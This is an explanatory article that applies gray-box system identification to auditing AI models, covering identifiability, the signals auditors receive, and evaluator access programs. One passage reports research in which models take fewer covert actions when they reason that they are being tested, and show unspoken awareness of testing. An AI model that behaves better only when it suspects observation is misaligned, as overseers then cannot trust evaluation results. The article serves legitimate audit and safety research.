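# Gray-box system identification and the audit of AI models that can be seen only in part

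## What gray-box identification is and how it applies to an AI model

System identification is the branch of control engineering that builds mathematical models of systems from measurements of their inputs and outputs. Engineers apply it to buildings, aircraft, rivers and chemical plants, usually to predict or control them. In gray-box identification, the engineer knows some of the system's mechanism, most often from physics, and uses measurements to fill in the rest. The engineer has to infer any quantities inside the system that no sensor measures.

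An outside auditor of an AI model is often in a similar position. The auditor can send inputs and record outputs, and may also receive some of the model's internal numbers, but rarely has the whole model. How much the engineers' methods can help depends on how closely an AI model resembles the systems those methods were designed for, so the comparison has to begin with the engineers' basic terms.

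### Systems, states and parameters

A system is anything that turns inputs into outputs over time. Its state consists of the internal quantities that, together with future inputs, determine its future outputs. Its parameters are the fixed numbers in its description, such as a heat capacity. Control engineers usually combine these in what they call state-space form:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), θ) + v(t)

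y(t) = g(x(t), θ) + e(t)

Here t counts time steps, x is the state, u the input, y the output and θ the parameters. The function f gives the next state, and g gives the part of the state that the sensors measure. Of the two noise terms, v stands for influences on the state that the model omits, and e for measurement errors. Sohlberg and Jacobsen (2008), in *Grey Box Modelling*, use this form for a steelworks line in which steel strip runs through four tanks of acid. Conservation of mass supplies most of f, but nobody knew in advance how fast the steel would use up the acid, so that part had to come from data.

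A heated room makes a simpler example. A thermometer measures the air temperature Ti, but the wall temperature Tw has no sensor. The engineer sets the heater power Φ and can read, though not choose, the outdoor temperature Ta. Two equations connect them:

Ci dTi/dt = a(Tw − Ti) + Φ

Cw dTw/dt = a(Ti − Tw) + b(Ta − Tw)

The heat capacities Ci and Cw are the energy needed to warm the air and the wall by one degree. The coefficient a measures how readily heat passes between the air and the wall, and b measures the same between the wall and the outdoors. Each line is an energy balance. Heat that leaves the air enters the wall, so the same term appears in both lines with opposite signs.

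The two equations simplify a model from *Identifying suitable models for the heat dynamics of buildings* (Bacher and Madsen, 2011), which studied a single-storey test building in Denmark using six days of five-minute readings. The paper's model also includes sunlight and noise, and the data eventually supported four internal temperatures instead of two. Round figures close to the paper's estimates are Ci = 1 and Cw = 3 kilowatt-hours per degree, and a = 1 and b = 0.2 kilowatts per degree.

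With these figures, a 3-kilowatt heater and an outside temperature of 0 °C, the room settles with the wall at 15 °C and the air at 18 °C. Now suppose the air is again at 18 °C and the heater at 3 kilowatts, but the wall is only at 10 °C because the heating has just come back on after a cold weekend. The thermometer reading is the same as before, but the air starts to cool at 5 °C an hour. The state of this system is therefore the pair (Ti, Tw), and the thermometer measures only Ti.

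With the same figures, a temperature gap between the air and the wall mostly closes within an hour or so (the time constant is about 44 minutes), while the building as a whole loses its heat with a time constant of about 20 hours. In state-space form, x is (Ti, Tw), u is (Φ, Ta), θ is (Ci, Cw, a, b), and the output is Ti plus thermometer error. Over a five-minute step, f adds one-twelfth of each temperature's hourly rate of change to that temperature, so in the cold-wall case the air cools by about 0.4 °C in the first step.

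### White, gray and black boxes

Engineers classify models by whether their content comes from prior knowledge, data or both. A white-box model of the room would use only prior knowledge. The engineer would look up the properties of plaster, wood and insulation and calculate all four parameters from them. A black-box model would be a flexible function, perhaps a neural network, that predicts the next air temperature from past readings and contains no physics. The gray-box model keeps the two energy balances and estimates the four parameters from data. Sohlberg and Jacobsen sum up the approach as "don't estimate what you already know but test your knowledge against experimental data".

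Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification* arranges models in a palette from white to black, with less physics in the darker shades. A physical model with a few unknown constants, like the room, counts as "off-white". In one of his examples, an immersion heater, the input is voltage and the output is water temperature. A linear model from voltage to temperature will fail because heating depends on power, which is proportional to the square of the voltage. Squaring the input first may be all the physics the engineer needs. Knowledge other than equations can also help. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) counts a system's steady-state behaviour and possible symmetries among the auxiliary information that a gray-box method can use. Such information matters for AI models, where equations with a known meaning are scarce.

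Building physical knowledge into a model can reduce its expected error. Ljung splits the expected squared error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains because no model in the chosen class matches the system exactly, and variance is the error that comes from fitting noise in the data. A more flexible class lowers bias but raises variance, while more measurements lower variance. Physical knowledge can ease this trade-off by making the class smaller while keeping good approximations in it. A wrong equation also makes the class smaller, but it adds bias that more data does not remove.

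Ljung credits Lotfi Zadeh with coining the term "system identification" in 1956 and traces two lines of method to the following decade. Karl Johan Åström and Torsten Bohlin proposed in 1965 to choose the parameters whose predictions best match the measurements, and B. L. Ho and Rudolf Kalman showed in 1966 how to construct a state-space model from a system's response to a short pulse. The gray-box variety was named later, and Sohlberg and Jacobsen attribute the idea of a "grey zone" between white and black to Bohlin in 1991. In the same year Tulleken, in *Application of the grey-box approach to parameter estimation in physicochemical models*, simplified physical models into a form familiar from black-box work and turned knowledge of the process into constraints on the parameters, which made estimation less demanding. The term was established by 1994, when *Automatica*, a leading control journal,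 published *A case study of Grey Box identification*. A common recent design keeps the physical equations and adds a flexible correction for whatever they leave out. Donati, Mammarella and colleagues (2025), in *A kernel-based approach to physics-informed nonlinear system identification*, estimate both parts together, because fitting the physics first and the correction afterwards distorts the physical parameters.

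### Two meanings of "gray-box"

In AI auditing, the same colours usually refer to how much of the model the auditor may access. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. Gray-box access lies in between and might include output scores or the activations of a few layers. The colours have also gained another meaning within engineering. Boos, Mälzer and colleagues, in *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*, observe that with the spread of machine learning the colours have come to refer less to the source of a model's content and more to whether a person can understand it. They conclude that "grey-box" has no clear definition.

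An auditor can have a gray-box *model*, whose structure comes partly from prior knowledge, without gray-box *access*, which is permission to see some of the internals. For example, someone with black-box access, who can only exchange text with an AI model, may still know its architecture from a published description and so have the start of a gray-box model. The reverse would happen if a company handed over activations from ten layers of a model but kept its design secret. In the room example, the first auditor is like an engineer who has the heat equations but no wall sensor, and the second is like a visitor who has drilled a sensor into the wall but knows no physics.

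The distinction matters in practice because the engineers' methods depend heavily on prior knowledge. More access lets an auditor measure more of the model, but it does not supply the equations that relate those measurements to the audit's question. Even an auditor who has every weight, and so can reproduce the model's arithmetic exactly with no parameters left to estimate, may not know which activations, if any, carry the property being audited.

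### A language model as a system

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For the text so far, each layer of the network computes activations, which are vectors of numbers. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits z into probabilities, giving token i the probability exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The software then draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model's weights stay the same throughout. The engineers' terms describe this process fairly well.

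| Term | Heated room | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input u | Heater power, outdoor temperature | Tokens |
| Output y | Thermometer reading | Logits and generated tokens |
| State x | Air and wall temperature | Activations for the text so far |
| Parameters θ | Ci, Cw, a, b | Weights |
| Randomness | Draughts, thermometer error | The draw of each new token |

Researchers define the state of a language model in different ways. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, define it as the token sequence. At each step either the user or the model adds one token to the sequence, and the output is its most recent stretch. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, a review of research on control theory and language models, define the state as the token sequence when they discuss prompting and as the activations across layers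 when they analyse the model itself as a dynamical system.

The state can be defined as either the token sequence or the activations, since the activations follow from the tokens and the weights. If the state is the token sequence, an auditor who can read the conversation sees all of it except any system prompt, meaning instructions that the provider has inserted out of view. According to the analysis in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024), a user can generally work out the state of a model without a system prompt, but not the state of a model with one. If the state consists of the activations, nearly all of it is hidden from an auditor who lacks the weights. Activations are still usually the more useful choice, because audits often ask what a model represents internally. With activations, a time step can be either a move from one token to the next or a move from one layer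 to the next while the model processes a single token. Some of the steering methods that Nosrati and colleagues review treat each layer as a time step.

### Where the likeness is weak

Bhargava and colleagues list several formal differences between language models and classical systems. A language model's state grows with every token, whereas the room's state is always two temperatures. The user and the model take turns adding to the state, whereas the heater and the wall act on the air simultaneously. Engineers can accommodate both differences with some care, but discrete inputs are harder to handle. If an engineer raises the heater power by one per cent, the room's response will be proportionally small. But no token is one per cent further along than "warm", and a small edit to a prompt may have a large effect.

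Bhargava and colleagues measured how large such effects can be. They searched for short prompts that, placed before a passage from Wikipedia, would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. In the models they tested, all small by present standards, prompts of at most ten tokens succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time for any of the 75 tokens that the model had originally ranked highest. Sometimes four tokens or fewer were enough to make one of the least likely continuations the most likely. An optimization algorithm found these prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how a model responds to ordinary rewording. They do show that an auditor cannot safely interpolate between tested prompts the way an engineer who has tried the heater at 1 and 3 kilowatts can estimate its effect at 2.

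A large number of parameters is also a difficulty, because estimating them takes many measurements. In simple curve-fitting, according to Ljung, the expected squared error on new data is roughly 1 + 2d/N times the error on the fitted data, where d is the number of parameters and N the number of measurements. Six days of five-minute readings give 1,728 measurements, so for the room's four parameters the factor is about 1.005. For a language model with seven billion weights, the approximation would not apply without many billions of measurements. An auditor who lacks the weights therefore cannot expect to estimate them all, and has to aim for something much smaller, such as one component of the model or a compact description of one behaviour.

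Perhaps the deepest difference is that no physical law fixes the meaning of an activation. The wall temperature in the room equations is a physical quantity. Energy balances constrain how it can change as the wall exchanges heat with the air, and anyone who doubts the estimate can put a thermometer in the wall. The architecture of a language model determines exactly how each activation depends on earlier ones, which is more precise than most physics, but it does not determine whether a given activation represents a date, a tone of voice or an intention to deceive.

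Even physics leaves modellers some choice in how to divide a system into parts, and that choice can change what a parameter means. Bacher and Madsen fitted a series of increasingly detailed models to the same building. In the simplest model, the interior heat capacity, Ci, represented the heat capacity of the entire building and was 2.07 kilowatt-hours per degree. In the most detailed model, where other components accounted for most of the heat storage, it was 0.09. The total thermal resistance between indoors and outdoors stayed between 5.28 and 5.40 degrees per kilowatt across all five selected models, so the finding about the building's overall insulation was robust.

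The auditor has an advantage over the engineer in repeating experiments. An auditor can usually restart a language model from the same text thousands of times, while a building cannot return to exactly the same condition for a second experiment, and each test may take days.

### From behaviour to labels

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), applied system identification to agents in 2020, and his analysis shows how important the problem of meaning is. He distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers its full input-output behaviour, and white-box knowledge covers the algorithm that produces this behaviour. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels that identify which module holds the agent's beliefs, which holds its preferences, and which selects actions. Access has the same three levels,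 and complete access at one level gives complete knowledge at that level. The difficult cases are those in which an investigator has only partial access or wants knowledge at a higher level than their access.

Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone does not determine the algorithm. In the room example, an engineer could replace the wall temperature with the gap between wall and air, rewrite both equations accordingly and predict exactly the same thermometer readings. Bitmead (2025), in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, notes that philosophers of science have long studied the same problem, in which observations underdetermine the unobservable workings behind them. This is mostly acceptable to control engineers, because they want a model for a purpose and any description that serves it will do. They can also restrict the candidates in advance with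 prior knowledge, or prefer the simplest one. The problem is harder for an auditor who asks whether a model has a hidden goal, because that question is about the internal description itself.

Armstrong thinks the step from algorithm to labels is even harder, because simplicity is no longer a reliable guide. Suppose an investigator has the correct diagram of an agent's modules and erases the labels. "Beliefs" and "preferences" may occupy similar places in the diagram, and if they do, swapping them doesn't change its structure. Worse, the investigator could assign almost the whole algorithm to the action selector and reduce the other two modules to mere channels. That description is simpler than the sensible one because it doesn't have to specify where one module ends and the next begins, so an investigator who prefers simpler descriptions will tend to choose it.

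Armstrong's remedy is to add assumptions about what the labels mean. One could assume, for instance, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs when new observations arrive. Each assumption rules out some of the absurd labellings, but the investigator has to supply it because they cannot learn it by observing the agent.

One critic of the argument about simplicity replied that sensible modules often make a description shorter. When two hockey teams switch ends, for example, it is easier to say that their goals have swapped than to describe every player's movements afresh. Armstrong answered that the division that shortens a description most may not be the one that isolates preferences, but agreed that the matter deserves empirical study. Another reader asked whether preferences have to be a module at all, since an observer might instead calculate them from many parts of the algorithm,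 none of which corresponds to preferences on its own. The exchange involved no experiments, so it does not show how often real AI models are this ambiguous. The requirement that labels rest on stated assumptions seems sound either way, and it applies to an auditor who wants to call a pattern of activations a "belief".

An audit that follows the engineers' pattern therefore begins by listing what the auditor can measure and already knows. The auditor then checks whether those measurements could determine the unknown parameters and the hidden state. After this check, the auditor chooses test inputs, fits the unknown parts, estimates internal states and tests the result, allowing for a model or an owner that distorts the measurements.

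## Listing what the auditor can measure and what is already known

Before fitting a model to the heated room, an engineer writes down the question, the available readings and the assumptions. The question might be how much warmer than the outdoors the room gets for each kilowatt of heating. The readings are the air temperature, the heater power and the outdoor temperature. The engineer assumes that the two energy balances hold and, less obviously, that the heater is the room's only source of heat.

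Suppose the last assumption is wrong because a refrigerator in the room gives off 0.3 kilowatts of heat. With the heater steady at 3 kilowatts and 0 °C outside, the air settles at 19.8 °C instead of 18 °C. The engineer divides 19.8 by 3 and gets 6.6 degrees per kilowatt instead of the true 6. Another week of the same readings would give 6.6 again. Any error in the assumed structure carries over into a gray-box model, so the engineer should also note the evidence for each assumption.

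An auditor of an AI model needs the same kind of list, starting with a question about a specific quantity. Instead of "Is the model biased?", the auditor could ask "How much more likely is the model to recommend company A than an equally suitable company B?" Output scores could be enough to answer this because it concerns the model's outputs. To determine whether the model has an internal goal of promoting company A, the auditor would need at least some activations.

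### The signals

| Signal | What it measures | Precision | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | Random draws from the model's possible answers | Error falls with the square root of the number of samples | The developer's servers |
| Top log-probabilities | Logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens | Nearly exact for those tokens, absent for the rest | The developer's servers |
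| Full logits | The score of every possible next token | Exact up to rounding | The developer's servers |
| Activations at chosen layers | The vectors that the network computes there | Exact up to rounding, but without labels | The developer's servers and recording code |
| Gradients | How fast a chosen output changes with small changes in inputs, activations or weights | Reliable only for small changes | The developer's servers, for an output the auditor chooses |
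| Fine-tuning | How the model behaves after further training | Varies with the data, settings and random seed | The auditor supplies data and the developer usually runs the training |
| Weights | Every parameter of the network | Exact, if the file matches the deployed model | The developer supplies the file and the auditor runs it |

Sampled text is the noisiest of these signals. If a behaviour has probability p, the share of n independent samples that show it has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For a behaviour that occurs in one answer in 100, 10,000 samples give a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. If the behaviour occurs in one answer in 100,000, 10,000 samples have a 90 per cent chance of containing no example of it.

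Output scores remove this sampling error for the next token. Under softmax, a token's log-probability is its logit minus a term shared by all tokens, so a complete set of log-probabilities determines the logits up to one constant. A list of the top 20 log-probabilities omits nearly the whole vocabulary. Even full logits help less with long answers, because the auditor cannot add up the probabilities of every possible continuation and must sample again.

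Rounding limits the precision of the scores. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the difference between two logits changes by 0.125, the relative odds of the two tokens change by about 13 per cent.

Text and scores can also reflect different systems, because safety filters and sampling settings may change the text a customer sees without affecting the logits. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in words, but the developer may show users only a summary. An auditor should record whether the text is raw or processed.

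Gradients are harder to use on a language model than on a room, because tokens are discrete. Fine-tuning changes the model under study, so if an auditor trains a model on harmful examples and it then gives harmful help, the auditor learns what the model can be trained to do, which helps bound its capabilities, but not what the original model would have done.

The developer's computers produce nearly all these signals, so the auditor should also note in the list which ones they could check independently. A later section covers false or altered measurements.

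### The prior knowledge

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is usually one of the things an auditor can be surest of. Many developers publish it, and the auditor can check it by comparing their own token counts with the server's. Mistakes are still easy to make, because a company's name is often a different token when a space comes before it.

An open-weight model's architecture is public in its code, but the auditor of a closed model may have only a partial description. The auditor can easily check some of that description, because the number of logits gives the vocabulary size and the length of an activation vector gives the network's width at that point. The number of layers is harder to confirm from activations recorded at two layers.

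Normalization is the rescaling that a network applies to its activations before further processing. A common version divides each vector by its root mean square, √(mean of x_i²), and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. An auditor who records activations before this step but treats them as if they came after it may give weight to differences in overall size that the division removes. The auditor can quickly test whether a recording comes from between the division and the multiplication, because every vector there should have a root mean square close to 1.

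If the developer made the audited model by further training a public base model, the base model can supply most of the structure and reduce the unknown part to what the training changed. The base model's weights are known exactly, but the auditor may have only the developer's word that the audited model started from them. Training documents are usually even weaker evidence, because they are often summaries and an auditor cannot tell from reading one what its writers omitted.

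### What auditors get in practice

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box, gray-box and white-box access for auditors. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) builds on that division to propose three access levels. It aims to define the "appropriate" access that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators, because the Code does not specify which signals that includes.

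Their first level, AL1, combines black-box access with minimal information, such as the system prompt, and might suit a minor update. AL2 adds gray-box access, such as logits, some activations and fine-tuning, and more information, including sampling settings. It might suit a release with a significant jump in capabilities. AL3 provides white-box access, including gradients and the ability to change activations, with detailed information on training data and safeguards. The authors interpret the levels as matching the Code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative". Their categories of information are training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safety measures. They do not include the network's architecture, which someone building a gray-box model needs first.

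Time is also part of access. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had a week.

In May 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argued for more access in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*. Apollo asks for raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and intermediate activations. Its general principle is that outside evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own. For example, where a developer can adjust activations to make a model less aware that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent tool. The Code already counts activations, gradients and logits as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators, where appropriate.

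Apollo's main argument for wider access is that models may behave better when they suspect a test. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted it. Apollo also cites Anthropic's study of its Mythos Preview model, in which probes and a tool that turns activations into words indicated unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the model put such awareness into words at a rate of 0.8 per cent. The o3 result is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the reasoning and observed the effect, whereas the 6.5 per cent figure depends on how well the tools detect awareness. Apollo would benefit from wider access, but both studies did need more than ordinary black-box access.

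These proposals use the colour labels inconsistently. Apollo describes its whole request as "white-box", whereas Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues class access to raw chains of thought as black-box and access to limited activations as gray-box. An auditor negotiating access would do better to name each signal than to rely on a colour label.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes broader access in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought.

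Anthropic then announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require certain redactions. Because "employee-like" describes a role, whether the team may read a given layer's activations depends on what comparable employees may read. A month earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see.

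In November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for several of them:

- **Apollo Research** will test selected models and training checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and will see relevant training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size of the project as six people for four months.
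- **METR** will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, sampling from its checkpoints and reading records of the model's behaviour.
- **Goodfire**, an interpretability company, will analyse model internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks with "a handful" of models, their raw chains of thought and selected internal tests.

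Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* does not mention activations or weights, and describes the access as not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, and Transluce will report which ones OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Of the four agreements, the one most directly concerned with internals produces findings mainly for the company itself.

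### Why developers limit access

Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) add in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that remote evaluation often exposes login credentials over the internet. An attacker who stole them might copy a model's weights, remove its safeguards or insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The researchers consider the risk especially significant for interfaces that provide logits, activations, fine-tuning or weights. Even log-probabilities can reveal a network's width, as a later section explains.

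Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) reported in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers stole a key to public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. The incidents support the developers' concern about remote access, but they also show that an evaluator can contain an attack.

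Several proposals would let evaluators see more without the developer handing over the model. A developer can run an evaluator's analysis on its own servers and return only the results. Evaluators can also work on site, using company devices, logged sessions and accounts limited to the task. Experts in patent lawsuits already read an opponent's source code this way, on secured computers from which they cannot take copies. To protect confidential information, METR staff also refer to each unreleased model by a codename, and only those working on its evaluation can see its outputs (METR, 2026).

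None of this stops evaluators from remembering what they learn, so Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators and requiring a cooling-off period before they may join a competitor. They argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects pose less risk than an employee who is free to leave for a rival. Cryptographic methods might eventually allow checks that reveal even less, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues judge that these methods probably need to become more efficient for large models.

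Confidentiality also affects what an audit can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose when they depended on redacted material. Readers have to trust METR about that material, so an auditor's list should mark which items the report may include.

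### A worked list

Suppose a software firm has fine-tuned a public language model into a purchasing assistant, and an auditor wants to know whether the assistant favours a supplier called Arden over its rival Belmont. The firm provides full logits and the activations from layers 20 and 40 of a 60-layer network. The auditor writes requests that both suppliers meet equally well, asks the model to answer with one name, and presents each request twice, with the order of the names reversed. The score for a request is

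D = ½ [(log P(Arden) − log P(Belmont)), Arden listed first + (log P(Arden) − log P(Belmont)), Belmont listed first]

Averaging over the two orders prevents a preference for whichever name comes first from looking like a preference for Arden. A score of 0 means no preference, and 0.7 means odds of about two to one for Arden. If a name has several tokens, log P(name) is the sum of each token's log-probability given the tokens before it.

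| Item | What the auditor has | How firmly it is established |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The average of D over 400 requests, for the assistant and for its base model | Depends on the auditor's judgement that the suppliers are equally suitable |
| Full logits | A score for every token at every step | Numerically precise apart from rounding; the firm's server produces them |
| Activations | One vector per token from each of layers 20 and 40 | Numerically precise, but with no labels and no record of the other 58 layers |
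| Architecture | The base model's published code | Vocabulary size and vector length match; the auditor assumes the rest |
| Tokenizer | The base model's published tokenizer | Token counts match on the auditor's test texts |
| Normalization | The formula in the published code | Firm for the base model; the firm states where it recorded the activations |
| Base model | Public weights | Exact numbers, but only the firm's word that it started from them |
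| Training documents | The firm's summary of its fine-tuning data | Weak, because omissions would not show |
| System prompt | The firm states that the test server adds none | Unchecked, and the customers' version may differ |

The base model is on the list because it may already prefer Arden, perhaps because Arden appears more often in its training text. Only the difference between the two averages is evidence of what the fine-tuning did. The system prompt matters because a single hidden sentence in it could make the live assistant favour Arden even if the fine-tuning did nothing, and tests on a server without that sentence would miss that effect.

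Rounding could hide a preference of 0.1, or odds of about 1.1 to one, in a single request. Over 400 requests, rounding errors largely average out, and differences between requests become the main source of uncertainty. If D has a standard deviation of 1 across requests, the standard error of its average is 1/√400, or 0.05.

An error in the assumed structure would not average out. Suppose the firm had added "Arden" to the vocabulary as a single new token, while the auditor still used the base model's tokenizer, which splits the name in two. The assistant would give most of Arden's probability to the new token, but the auditor would add up the scores of the two old ones. The calculated D could then be near zero or negative even though the model strongly favours Arden. Token counts on texts that mention Arden would expose the change, so the auditor should include the companies' names in the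 tokenizer check. The auditor might also notice a longer list of logits, unless the firm had reused one of the spare slots that many vocabularies contain.

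## Checking whether the unknown parameters can be determined

An auditor's list of signals and assumptions shows what is missing, but not whether the available measurements could supply it. Engineers check this before they collect data. If two sets of parameter values would produce identical readings, further measurements of the same kind cannot show which set is right.

Richard Bellman and Karl Johan Åström gave this check its name in *On Structural Identifiability* (1970). They asked how much measurements of a system's inputs and outputs can reveal about its internal structure, and which experiments would determine its internal couplings uniquely. The test assumes that the model's equations are correct and the measurements perfect. *Structural Identifiability of Compartmental Models* (Meshkat and Shiu, 2025) defines a parameter as globally identifiable if such measurements leave only one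 possible value for it, locally identifiable if they leave a finite number, and unidentifiable if they leave infinitely many. The definitions allow for exceptions at a few special parameter values.

### The transfer-function test on the room

For linear equations like the room's, engineers can make this check with the transfer function, which describes how the output responds to an input over time. They obtain it with the Laplace transform, which turns differential equations into algebraic ones by replacing each time derivative with multiplication by a variable s. Whyte (2021), in *Model structures and structural identifiability*, recommends this method to newcomers because it is conceptually simpler than the alternatives.

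Suppose the room starts at the outdoor temperature with the heater off, and the engineer measures all temperatures from that starting point. The two energy balances become

(Ci s + a) Ti = a Tw + Φ

(Cw s + a + b) Tw = a Ti + b Ta

Solving the second equation for Tw and substituting the result into the first removes the unmeasured wall temperature:

Ti = [(Cw s + a + b) Φ + ab Ta] / [Ci Cw s² + (Ci(a + b) + a Cw) s + ab]

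Perfect readings of heater power and air temperature determine the fraction that multiplies Φ. Multiplying its top and bottom by the same number would not change it, so the engineer divides both by Ci Cw. The fraction is then (β1 s + β0)/(s² + α1 s + α0), and the readings determine its four coefficients:

β1 = 1/Ci

β0 = (a + b)/(Ci Cw)

α1 = a/Ci + (a + b)/Cw

α0 = ab/(Ci Cw)

The engineer can now calculate the parameters from the coefficients. β1 gives Ci. Dividing β0 by β1 gives (a + b)/Cw, and subtracting that from α1 leaves a/Ci, which gives a. Dividing α0 by a/Ci gives b/Cw. Subtracting this from (a + b)/Cw leaves a/Cw, which gives Cw and then b. Each step has only one answer, so all four parameters are globally identifiable. With the room's figures, the coefficients are 1, 0.4, 1.4 and 0.067, and the steps give Ci = 1, a = 1, Cw = 3 and b = 0.2. The exception is a = 0, when no heat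 passes between air and wall and the thermometer reading contains no information about the wall.

### An unknown gain

The result changes if the heater has a numbered dial but no power meter. The engineer knows the dial setting u, and the power is Φ = ku, where the gain k, in kilowatts per mark, is unknown. Multiplying Ci, Cw, a, b and k by the same factor multiplies both sides of each energy balance by that factor, so every temperature stays the same. In the transfer function, β1 becomes k/Ci and β0 becomes k(a + b)/(Ci Cw), while α1 and α0 do not change. There are now five unknowns but only four coefficients. The steps above still give k/Ci, a/Ci, a/Cw and b/Cw. From these the engineer can calculate the ratio of any two parameters, but not the value of any single parameter.

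If k is 0.5, for example, the room gives the same readings as one with twice the heat capacities, twice the heat transfer and a heater that supplies 1 kilowatt per mark. The two rooms have the same time constants, because these are ratios, and the same wall temperature at every moment. Both warm by 3 degrees per mark. But the original room warms by 6 degrees per kilowatt and the other by 3, so we cannot tell from the readings how much each kilowatt warms the room, which was the question in the previous section.

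In *A step towards digital operations*, Huang, Bacher and colleagues (2023) faced a similar problem with laboratory freezers that run at −80 °C. Their data contained temperatures and the compressor's on-off signal, but no measurement of cooling power. In their equations for the chamber and its walls, only products of a heat capacity and a thermal resistance affect the temperatures, so doubling every capacity and halving every resistance leaves the predicted temperatures unchanged. The fitted models still predicted the chamber temperature with a typical error below 0.19 °C. The researchers suggest interpreting relative changes in the parameters rather than their absolute values, which could be enough to notice a deteriorating freezer.

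An AI auditor faces an unknown gain when a service returns only sampled text and does not disclose its sampling temperature, T. The softmax is applied after every logit is divided by T, so multiplying all the logits and T by the same factor leaves every probability unchanged. For a choice between two one-token supplier names, the auditor can learn which the model prefers and on which requests the preference is strongest. The size of the difference between the two logits remains unknown until the provider discloses T.

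### Repairing an unidentifiable model

Measuring the heater's power at one dial setting would determine k, and with it everything else. According to Meshkat and Shiu, epidemic modellers often make similar repairs by treating some parameters as known, adding a measurement, or rewriting the model in terms of parameter combinations that the data can determine. In one model of cancer immunotherapy, six parameters were unidentifiable, but fixing any suitable pair of them determined the other four.

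Adding a realistic detail can instead make a model unidentifiable. Suppose heat also escapes directly from the air to the outdoors through a draughty window, at a rate g(Ta − Ti). If the outdoor temperature stays constant, the heater's effect on the air still provides only four coefficients, and there are again five unknowns. A draughty room with Ci = 1, Cw = 2.43, a = 0.9, b = 0.072 and g = 0.1 responds to the heater exactly as the original room does. With the heater at 3 kilowatts and 0 °C outside, the air settles at 18 °C in both, but the wall settles at 15 °C in the original room and 16.7 °C in the draughty one. Meshkat and Shiu report a theorem that models of this kind, with one input and one output, are unidentifiable if heat or material can leave by more than one route. A change in outdoor temperature would distinguish the two rooms, because outdoor air acts directly on the indoor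 air only in the draughty one.

Whether a parameter is identifiable therefore depends on the model and the set of measurements. A review of 255 variants of Covid transmission models found that some parameters were identifiable in most variants, but none was identifiable in all of them.

### Practical identifiability

Real measurements are limited and noisy. Suppose the engineer turns the heater to 3 kilowatts in a room that starts at the outdoor temperature, and records the air temperature for only an hour. The wall has barely warmed by then, so little heat has reached the outdoors. Raising b from 0 to 0.4 would change the last reading by about 0.003 °C. The parameter b is structurally identifiable, but the engineer cannot determine it from this experiment with an ordinary thermometer, so engineers call it practically non-identifiable.

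The Fisher information matrix measures how much the data can reveal about each parameter. If y_t is the model's prediction at time t and the measurement errors are independent with standard deviation σ, its entries are

F_ij = (1/σ²) Σ_t (∂y_t/∂θ_i)(∂y_t/∂θ_j)

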